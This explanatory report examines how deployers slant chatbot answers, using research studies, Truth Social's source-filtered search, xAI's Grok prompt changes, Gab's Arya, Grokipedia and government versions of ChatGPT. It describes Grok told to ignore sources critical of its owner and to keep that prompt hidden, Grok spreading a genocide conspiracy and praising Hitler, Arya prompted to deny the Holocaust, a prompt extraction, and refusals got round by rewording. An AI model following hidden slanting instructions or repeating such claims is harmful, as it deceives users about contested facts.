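*Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models use medical texts. The researchers collected about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19, 116 of which promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. They used a statistical method to find words that tended to occur together, and a linguist used the results to describe contrasting styles of argument. They then put questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini,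 Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B, with and without passages from these texts, and scored how closely the answers resembled the texts, with 1 as the closest possible match.

For texts that promoted the disputed drugs, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 without the passages to 0.87 with them. For texts about research ethics, it stayed at 0.78. The paper's prose and its table of statistical tests are inconsistent about which differences are significant, so the sizes are a better guide. Part of the rise was inevitable because the prompt restricted models to the supplied passages, and an answer drawn from an article on hydroxychloroquine will resemble that article even if it describes the claims neutrally.

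### Instructions, personas and loaded words

In one example from the same experiment, Gemini answered without any retrieved documents and explained that trials had found no significant benefit from hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. The researchers then told it to answer in line with a particular ideology, and gave it a description of that ideology and some typical vocabulary. Gemini reversed its answer, writing that the combination "has shown promise" and could be an effective treatment.

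A follow-up suggests that such instructions matter more than the randomness of the model's output. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four models at five sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Effect sizes, which roughly express the share of variation that a factor explains, were 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature and 0.57 to 0.70 for whether the prompt described the ideology. Similarity to the slanted texts was generally lowest at 0.1, so a tester who picks a low temperature to get repeatable answers may slightly underestimate the slant.

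In a further test, GPT-4o-mini read the same ideological material with an instruction to remain strictly neutral. Its answers became less like the slanted texts, but their vocabulary changed more than their meaning. The model may have dropped some loaded words while keeping more of the underlying claims.

How far instructions can move a model varies more on political questionnaires. In the persona experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, adding the label "right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B by 7.2 points on a social axis that runs from −10 to 10. The much smaller Mistral 7B moved 2.7 points, and Qwen2.5 7B moved 1.4.

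Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, instead found that system prompts had little effect on most models' answers. They told models to answer from a left or right position, then asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Adding specific positions on topics such as immigration and gun control to the prompts made little difference. The main exceptions were Google's Gemma 2 2B and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano.

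The two experiments had some models in common, including Llama 3.1 8B, which moved about 4 points on each axis in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment but little in Bianchi and colleagues'. Differences in design could explain this. Bianchi and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and placed four harmless sample questions, such as whether to take off shoes indoors, between the political instruction and the test. They also allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, while Bernardelle and colleagues offered four degrees of agreement.

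Slanted examples worked better than instructions. When Bianchi and colleagues replaced the harmless samples with political questions and partisan answers, most models shifted, especially on economics, and more examples shifted them further. A control experiment cast doubt on much of this. When the researchers reversed the questions, so that "yes" meant the opposite position, most models shifted in the wrong direction. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. Another possibility is that the examples mainly changed how readily a model said "yes". Gemma and the two GPT-5 models still shifted as expected, and the GPT-5 models did so in six languages in a final test that used both versions of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English.

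A perspective setting can also have unintended political effects. When Bernardelle and colleagues grouped their personas by theme, without adding political labels, business personas tended to give more pro-market answers and history personas more left-leaning ones. Some of the original descriptions contained political cues, so the job itself may not be the cause. Still, a deployer who tells a chatbot to answer as a finance chief has good reason to test what else that instruction changes.

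Word choice in a question can also change which side a model supports. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9 percent of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2 percent for closed ones. The closed models also differed from one another in multiple-choice tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent.

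Building an assumption into the question, such as pressure on public services or a contribution to economic growth, had a larger effect. The gap between the two sides' versions averaged 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terminology. Users who stated their ideology also got answers closer to their own views. These cues came from the user, but a system prompt is part of the same text the model processes. If it has similar effects, the ministry's instruction to write "riot" could change how the chatbot judges the soldiers as well as which noun it uses.

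### When a model resists its sources

The text a model is given can contradict what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the textbook example of a prompt which states that the capital of France is London. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues created conflicts of this type by swapping names in supplied passages, and found that models tended to keep to what they had learned. Later work showed that this resistance to false documents depended on how crude the swaps were. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models readily accepted contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

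Models also differ in how easily supplied text changes their answers about a fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, describes conflicts within a model's learned knowledge that arise when the training data contain contradictory accounts. Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that facts with more of this internal conflict were harder to change by supplying text, though one might expect them to be easier.

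On matters of opinion, models' resistance to slanted sources varies by issue. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in 39 percent of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95 percent of the time when it had no arguments to read. Every model that took the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments did not shift its position. In a few cases, models shifted away from the side they had read. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12 percent more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

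The ministry's layer would probably meet little of this resistance. Its documents are coherent and true, so they contradict nothing the model learned in training, which included little about Port Ansel. A layer that denied a famous massacre would meet more resistance, although Xie and colleagues' result suggests that a well-written denial could still succeed.

Even a model that accepts the documents it is given can add claims they don't support. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using one article at a time as the only evidence. An automatic checker flagged 7.8 percent of GPT-4o-mini's sentences as unsupported or contradicted by the article. The rate was about 14 percent for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and 21.3 percent for DeepSeek 7B.

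A second program, which sorted the flagged sentences into left- and right-leaning, labeled 67.5 percent of them left-leaning. Even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet, the figure was 63.2 percent. Errors were more common where the model was less certain of its next word, and in DeepSeek and Llama greater uncertainty also made a left-leaning error more likely. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on a learned leaning when they guess.

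The classifier is the weak point in this argument. It was trained on whole articles, was only moderately accurate and had no "neutral" option. If it tended to label neutral sentences left-leaning, the figures would be much the same, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that it was more accurate for one side than the other. If the finding holds, a conservative deployer could load only conservative sources and still get some left-leaning sentences.

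### From the laboratory to a working chatbot

None of these experiments tested a truth layer that a deployer had built for the public. The researchers chose the documents and wrote the instructions themselves. Most experiments changed one control at a time, whereas in a working product the system prompt, source list, ranking and output filter act together. The COVID-19 experiments combined two controls, and slanted passages had the strongest effect when the prompt also described the ideology, so tests of a single control may understate the effect of a full layer. Finding out what a particular product does requires auditing it.

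The models are also mostly small or old. The newest, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are not their companies' flagships and appeared only in the test of wording and user ideology. Results from smaller models don't show how a flagship would behave. It might detect that the documents omit one side and tell the user, or it might follow the deployer's instructions more closely.

Finally, the scores measure text, and another model or a formula produced most of them. A shift of 0.74 points on a five-point scale might change a reader's mind or go unnoticed. Bernardelle and colleagues say they did not test effects on users, and the other experiments described here did not test them either.

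## Party-political chatbots and answer engines

In August 2025 Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, launched a search chatbot called Truth Search AI. Like the ministry in the Port Ansel example, the network's owner hadn't trained the model, which came from Perplexity, but could configure which sources the model used. Within days, reporters were comparing the tool with Perplexity's own public service, so there is unusually good evidence of how the configuration affected the answers.

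### Truth Search AI

Trump Media (2025), which owns Truth Social, announced that the tool would "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users". In the same announcement, a Perplexity executive promised "transparent citations that allow anyone to dig deeper". Neither mentioned that the tool might search only part of the web.

Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compared Truth Social's Truth Search AI with the free version of Perplexity by putting the same seven questions to both at about the same time. Six were political, such as what happened on January 6, 2021, and whether Trump lost the 2020 election. The seventh was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was good. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Its other links went to Fox Business, the Washington Times and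 the Epoch Times. Perplexity's public version linked to a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico. The two tools had no sources in common, but most of their answers were similar.

Truth Social almost certainly controlled the chatbot's answers by selecting its sources, but nobody who could see the configuration has confirmed this. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was a customer of its programming interface and that any limit on sources would come from the customer's side. Perplexity's spokesman then told the Washington Post that Truth Social had used "source selection" and that Perplexity did not know which sites were on the list. Harwell (2025) reports in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that the spokesman later softened this to "probably", because Perplexity doesn't see what developers do with its service. Trump Media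 did not respond to Axios, and its spokeswoman responded to the Post by calling the paper's reporters partisan hacks. The case for a filter therefore depends on the pattern of links, but it is strong, because an open search for film reviews would be unlikely to favour Fox News.

Trump Media had sued Axios and the Post for defamation, so it helps that a technology site, Android Authority, saw the same pattern. For *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025), its reviewer asked both tools about the economic policies of the previous US administration. Perplexity's paid version drew on up to 20 sources, while Truth Search AI relied mostly on Fox News, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. The reviewer saw no significant bias in the answers. On public feeling about the Trump administration, Truth Search AI matched Perplexity's overall analysis but got the approval ratings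 significantly wrong.

Some answers contradicted the president. Harwell found that the tool described tariffs as a tax on Americans, rejected the claim of a stolen election, and called the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments a potential conflict of interest. Trump had posted that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", and the tool replied that it wasn't, citing federal figures. Trump had signed an order against "woke AI" a month earlier. The Bulwark, a political news site, asked the tool five questions a few months later. The Independent's *Trump’s own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* reports that it still disputed Trump's statements on tariffs, the election and the Capitol riot.

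This is partly because conservative outlets report many of the same facts as other outlets. When Harwell asked for the best president, the tool answered that Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president, citing a Fox News article, and added that conservative commentators often chose Trump. A filter that allows a site lets in its poll and court reporting along with its commentary. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell that powerful people can insist that what was true yesterday is no longer true, but can't change archived records.

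The model's training data probably also contributed. It would have included a lot of text about the 2020 election, which a filter on web searches doesn't remove. These tests can't show how much each explanation matters, because the political questions were about famous events that both the permitted outlets and the training data cover at length. A source filter might matter more for an obscure event like Port Ansel.

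So filtering sources does not reliably change the conclusions, at least on well-covered subjects, but it may still do harm. The reporters compared answers by reading them and did not count facts, so they could have missed omissions like those that separate the ministry's answer from the union's. A reader who followed the links to "dig deeper" would also have landed mainly on Fox News.

Truth Search AI's reach is probably small. Truth Social received 22.5 million visits in March 2026, according to figures from the traffic monitor Similarweb cited by CJR, while Elon Musk's network X received 4.4 billion. The history of X's chatbot, Grok, shows what a company can do with instructions instead of a list of sites.

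### Grok's instructions

Musk's company xAI both develops Grok and deploys it on X, so it can use every control point. Musk has described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". In 2025 outsiders repeatedly found that someone had changed Grok's instructions on a political subject. xAI twice blamed a change it said was unauthorised, and later blamed a faulty update.

In the first case, in February, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This is a form of source selection, but it filters by conclusion instead of by site. Truth Social's filter would let through a critical report if Fox News published it, whereas xAI's instruction excluded reports that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, wherever they appeared. Filtering by conclusion controls answers more directly, but it is also more embarrassing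 when someone reads the instruction.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he blamed a former OpenAI employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He added that Musk had not been involved, that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. That last claim is doubtful. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident. If his account of the employee is right, one person could, without any review, change what Grok told the public about the company's owner.

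After the reversal, Nolan asked Grok about Musk, and it answered bluntly that Musk amplifies disinformation. By April, testers found that Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was the same, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspects further training or some other control on the server. An ordinary model update could also explain the change, and nobody outside xAI can tell which it was. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

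Some evidence suggests that xAI also influences Grok's politics through training. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider, that advised the people who label training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Publishing Grok's system prompt wouldn't reveal such labels, because they affect the model during training.

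In the second case, on 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to X users who had asked about something else. One had posted a picture of a dog, and another wanted a baseball player's statistics. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. In several replies Grok wrote that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI soon announced that "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not say who had made the change. It promised to tighten its reviews, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its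 prompts.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the same change, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

The instruction came to light quickly because it also affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. Had it affected only questions about South Africa, users would have seen a slanted answer to a relevant question, and most would have had no reason to suspect the prompt.

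### July 2025

In the third case, xAI made some of the changes openly. In June, Grok answered a question about political violence by saying that attacks from the American right tend to be deadlier, a claim supported by several studies. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Within about ten days, xAI had made several changes to Grok's instructions.

| Date | Change to the instructions | What followed |
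|---|---|---|
| about 6 July | treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims | answers on political violence and on the Democrats shifted to the right |
| 7 July, late evening | an update restored old lines, including one about not being afraid to offend | praise for Hitler; xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours |
| 11 July | don't blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media | further movement to the right, especially on government and the economy |
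| 15 July | "politically incorrect" claims allowed again; a separate line for Grok 4 told it not to rely on Musk's views | |

PolitiFact quotes the first set of instructions, which xAI had made public by then along with Grok's other prompts. Soon afterwards, a user posted an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen of the AI education group CivAI traced such answers to the new prompt. The instruction about the media resembles a ranking rule. It leaves every source available but tells the model to give some less weight, and a reader who checked the links might notice nothing.

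On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had brought back outdated instructions. The company said it had found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and watching how the answers change. The lines included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow users' extremist posts. Musk had already said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

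This explanation is more detailed than the earlier ones, and it fits with the worst replies appearing in conversations on X. But xAI had deliberately added the line about politically incorrect claims a day or two earlier, and the explanation doesn't establish how much that line contributed, which only xAI could test.

The New York Times came closest to running such a test from outside. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to judge under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the data pointed to the left.

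By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. These tests are the best evidence in the Grok cases that a deployer's instructions caused a slant, because the reporters changed the prompt and kept the questions the same. The shifts in both directions also show that such instructions are imprecise. Bianchi and colleagues found in the laboratory that system prompts hardly moved most models, so Grok may be more responsive than most, or "politically incorrect" may be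 an unusually effective phrase.

Westwood, Grimmer and a colleague asked Americans to judge how the major models released by late summer 2025 answered contentious political questions. Respondents rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. This seems to conflict with the Times's finding, but both can be true. The Times measured how far Grok's answers moved when the prompt changed, while the survey compared Grok with its rivals, and a model can move to the right and still be to the left of its rivals. If respondents read answers written without X's instructions, they were also judging different answers from those X's users saw.

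### When Grok 4 looked up its owner's opinion

A few days after the antisemitic posts, users found the new Grok 4 looking up Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its reasoning log showed that Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, commenting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", before it answered "Israel".

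Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, which Grok readily printed. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. His best guess was that Grok had learned in training that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it used Musk's opinion as a guide when asked for its own. When he replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides, which supports his guess. The behaviour was also inconsistent. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

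xAI's explanation on 15 July largely matched Willison's. The company added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, a comment in the prompt had acknowledged that the behaviour was wrong for "a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

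If this account is right, Grok 4's habit was not a truth layer in the sense used here, because nobody had told the model to treat Musk as an authority, although the result for readers was much the same as if somebody had. A slanted answer is therefore not enough to infer a hidden instruction. People could tell the difference in this case only because Grok showed its searches and its prompt, and many chatbots show neither.

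### Gab's Arya

Gab, a social network with many far-right users, has gone further than xAI in writing conclusions directly into a prompt. WIRED reported in February 2024 that Gab had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Users later got the default chatbot, Arya, to print its system prompt, which listed beliefs Arya was to hold, including that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated and that climate change is a scam.

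These are approved statements like the ministry's line about the Port Ansel riot, except that they are false. Arya can repeat them without a source filter because the prompt supplies the conclusion before any search. Gab's reputation gives its users some warning, but someone who sees an answer copied elsewhere wouldn't have that warning.

### Grokipedia

Musk released Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Grok's instructions affect only what Grok writes, but any search engine can find Grokipedia's pages, and any chatbot that searches the web can cite them. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia. A deployer that allows Grokipedia as a source therefore relies on xAI's choice of material, even if it didn't intend to.

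Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly the whole site with a copy of Wikipedia and found that much of its text derives closely from Wikipedia, although its articles are much longer. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects resembled their Wikipedia versions less than other articles did. In a random sample, the rewriting was concentrated on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history.

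Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors have rated "generally unreliable" or blacklisted, including dozens of links to sites such as Infowars, which spreads conspiracy theories, and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. The same pattern appeared in quality ratings by outside scholars. Those ratings help answer an objection that Grokipedia's supporters could raise, which is that Wikipedia's editors are not impartial judges of a rival and that the project was meant to escape their judgement.

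*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted the citations by type and found that academic work and journalism made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, while every other category made up a larger share. This was true both of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles and of 200 articles, collected in September 2026, on core topics that Wikipedia's community considers most important.

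| | Most-revised articles | Core topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which Grokipedia has the lower academic share | 69% | 88% |
| User-generated content, share of Wikipedia's citations | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| User-generated content, share of Grokipedia's citations | 6.6% | 3.9% |

The second set matters because the most-revised articles tend to be disputed ones, where one might expect an alternative encyclopedia to differ. The gap in academic sources was more consistent on core topics. Grokipedia also cites fewer sources per thousand words, so readers of its longer articles have fewer sources to check in any given passage.

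None of these figures measures how slanted the text is. Truth Search AI's answers can be ordinary even when the links beneath them are unusual, and a Grokipedia article that cites a poor source may still closely copy a sound Wikipedia article. The lower similarity of the political articles is better evidence that the content differs, but a similarity score doesn't measure whether a rewrite made an article worse.

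### The left, other countries and the 2026 midterms

The well-documented cases are all American, and the deployers are all on the right or, in xAI's case, owned by someone who wants the product to be less "woke". There is no comparable record of a left-wing party, union or campaign group giving a public chatbot a hidden list of sources or a set of approved conclusions. One plausible reason is that there is less demand for such chatbots on the left. Free Systems reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all the models they judged, and people who are fairly content with ChatGPT have less reason to build a rival. Press attention must also play a part, because a chatbot that belongs to Trump or Musk attracts reporters who would never test one on a local campaign's website.

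Research outside the United States has mostly concerned general-purpose models. Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and asked which party to choose in a Japanese election with eleven parties on the ballot. They varied each voter's sex, region and policy views, and collected 36,300 answers. The answers can show how a model connects policies with parties, but no Japanese party had configured any of the models.

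The same is true of the largest test from the 2026 midterm campaign. On 21 October Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It put the question three times for each race, with web search turned on, and told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

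| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Choice within those answers | 97.4% Democrat | 91.7% Republican |

Local politics had only a limited effect on the models' picks. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

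Grok's sources may account for part of its result. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. This suggests that Grok's recommendations depended on what it found through search. But 林 notes that the follow-up also changed the question, so the refusals can't be attributed to the lack of search alone.

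No campaign had set these models up, and Convovo did not restrict their sources. Parikh's explanation is that a model chooses its own search terms, which already reflect what it treats as important about a candidate. A search can therefore be one-sided even when the model has access to the whole web. xAI may also have influenced Grok's result. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the researchers noticed that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions hidden from the person making the request. If those instructions concerned politics, Grok's result would partly reflect a truth layer.

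OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo confirmed that both consumer apps refused the question. However, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh told reporters that simple rewording got round the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. OpenAI's objection is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but it offers little reassurance about other products, because a campaign, newspaper or advocacy group would use the developer interface to build a voting guide. Such a guide could lean heavily towards one party even if nobody at the organisation had chosen a source or written a political instruction.

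This probably affected a modest number of voters. Only 8 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for election information, and most of those wanted to know where candidates stood on issues. For that purpose, the consumer apps matter more than the developer interface. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers with 15 ordinary voter questions and five questions on disputed claims for each state it covered, in English and Spanish. It also recorded which kinds of sources the models cited. Like Convovo, ISD examined the developers' models, not chatbots that campaigns had configured.

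## National versions and government-prescribed answers

Governments have more power than political parties over which chatbots people can use, because they can put a tailored model into offices and schools and regulate or block its competitors. Some, like the United Arab Emirates and Estonia, make agreements with particular developers, while China sets rules for every chatbot offered to its public. Governments and companies announce far more of these systems than outsiders get to test, so much of the evidence is about intentions.

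### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments data centres in their own countries and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture. In return, partner countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The first phase aimed for ten projects with countries or regions. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

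The first partner was the UAE, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American infrastructure. Computer Weekly pointed out that the lobby group Freedom House had just ranked the UAE among the world's worst countries for political rights and civil liberties.

The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* objects that OpenAI's documents never made clear how far a customized version could go. It asks whether ChatGPT would give the same information about minorities, dissent and religious freedom in every country. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the site that "you can't conflate governments and humans", because human rights belong to humans. A contract with a ministry reflects what the ministry wants, which may not be what the people reading the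 answers want.

### The version for the UAE

Semafor reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The article is the fullest account of a government seeking a politically tailored ChatGPT. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the national security adviser, and leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund.

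OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the fine-tuned version was for use by the country's government. The political details came from unnamed sources, one of whom had worked on the project and said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. The partners were still working out the details, and Albergotti reported only that the finished version "may come with content restrictions".

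The chatbot could follow a political line by declining to criticise the ruling family, for example, or by explaining the UAE's part in the war in Yemen as the government does. Readers would at least notice from a refusal that something was missing, while the government's account of the war would look like any other answer.

Officials who use a government tool know who employs them, so they are less likely than pupils to mistake its answers for impartial search results. But if they use a tailored model to draft letters, lessons and public guidance, its slant could reach people who have never used it.

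According to Albergotti, OpenAI adjusts an existing model through post-training because retraining a whole model for each country would cost too much. A source at the company said that subtle changes can help a model make better use of the dialect samples already in its original training data. Training examples in Emirati Arabic would teach the model dialect, just as examples that praise government policy would teach it a political line, and neither change would appear in the system prompt.

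The global version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE, so residents would still have a second chatbot to compare with the government's. Albergotti reported that it would work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits content, and that OpenAI planned to notify users when a restriction applied. In a hypothetical example, someone who asked about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content might see a message that the request violates local law.

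On the day of the Semafor report, OpenAI published its own account of localization, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It names Estonia as a pilot and refers to the rest only as efforts "with other countries". OpenAI promises in it that localization will not change the substance or balance of facts. That promise is made for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it might not cover a tool that G42 supplies to civil servants.

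OpenAI also had a financial reason to please the UAE. Albergotti notes that MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares the previous October, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking another $50 billion. OpenAI was again seeking Gulf money when Altman returned to Abu Dhabi in November, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). This doesn't prove the investors asked for anything in return, but a developer will find it harder to refuse a customer that is also a source of capital.

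### What the UAE has announced since

Four days after the Semafor report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to build AI into back-office work, starting with procurement and staffing. The emirate wants to have the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. A senior official later said Abu Dhabi's partnership with OpenAI had also begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*).

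On 2 November Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of several agreements. Gulf News published the state news agency's text as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One agreement covers the national oil company and another covers Mubadala, a sovereign investor. A five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, is meant to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education.

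The agreement closest to a truth layer is the Machine-Readable Government initiative, which converts a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc explains in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) that officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and that they make the final decision. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) distinguishes the government's ambition from what exists so far, a single pilot on food imports.

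Government-prescribed answers about import rules are much easier to defend than a chatbot with a political line. The government writes the rules, so its own text is the right source, just as a bank is the right source for its own fees. An importer who is refused could also check the rule the official cites.

The state news agency's text doesn't mention a ChatGPT with local speech restrictions. The November agreements confirm a close partnership, but the most contentious part of the Semafor report has remained unconfirmed since February.

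| Claim about the UAE | Who made it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was fine-tuning a version for government use | OpenAI officials, to Albergotti | confirmed as a project, with no announced release |
| The UAE hoped for a political line like the monarchy's | one unnamed person who worked on the project | unconfirmed |
| The version might restrict some content | Albergotti, from people familiar with the project | unconfirmed |
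| Global ChatGPT would stay, with notices about legal restrictions | Albergotti, describing OpenAI's plans | a stated plan |
| AI helps officials check food imports against regulations | the state news agency, in Gulf News | running as a pilot |
| OpenAI's models will spread through government, business and education | the same agency text | agreed for five years |

### Estonia's school version

Estonia also has a national version of ChatGPT, but its purpose and public record are different. The AI Leap programme began in 2025 and is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s. Its app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education systems. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a team that included the education ministry tailored the app, which has reached nearly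 all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

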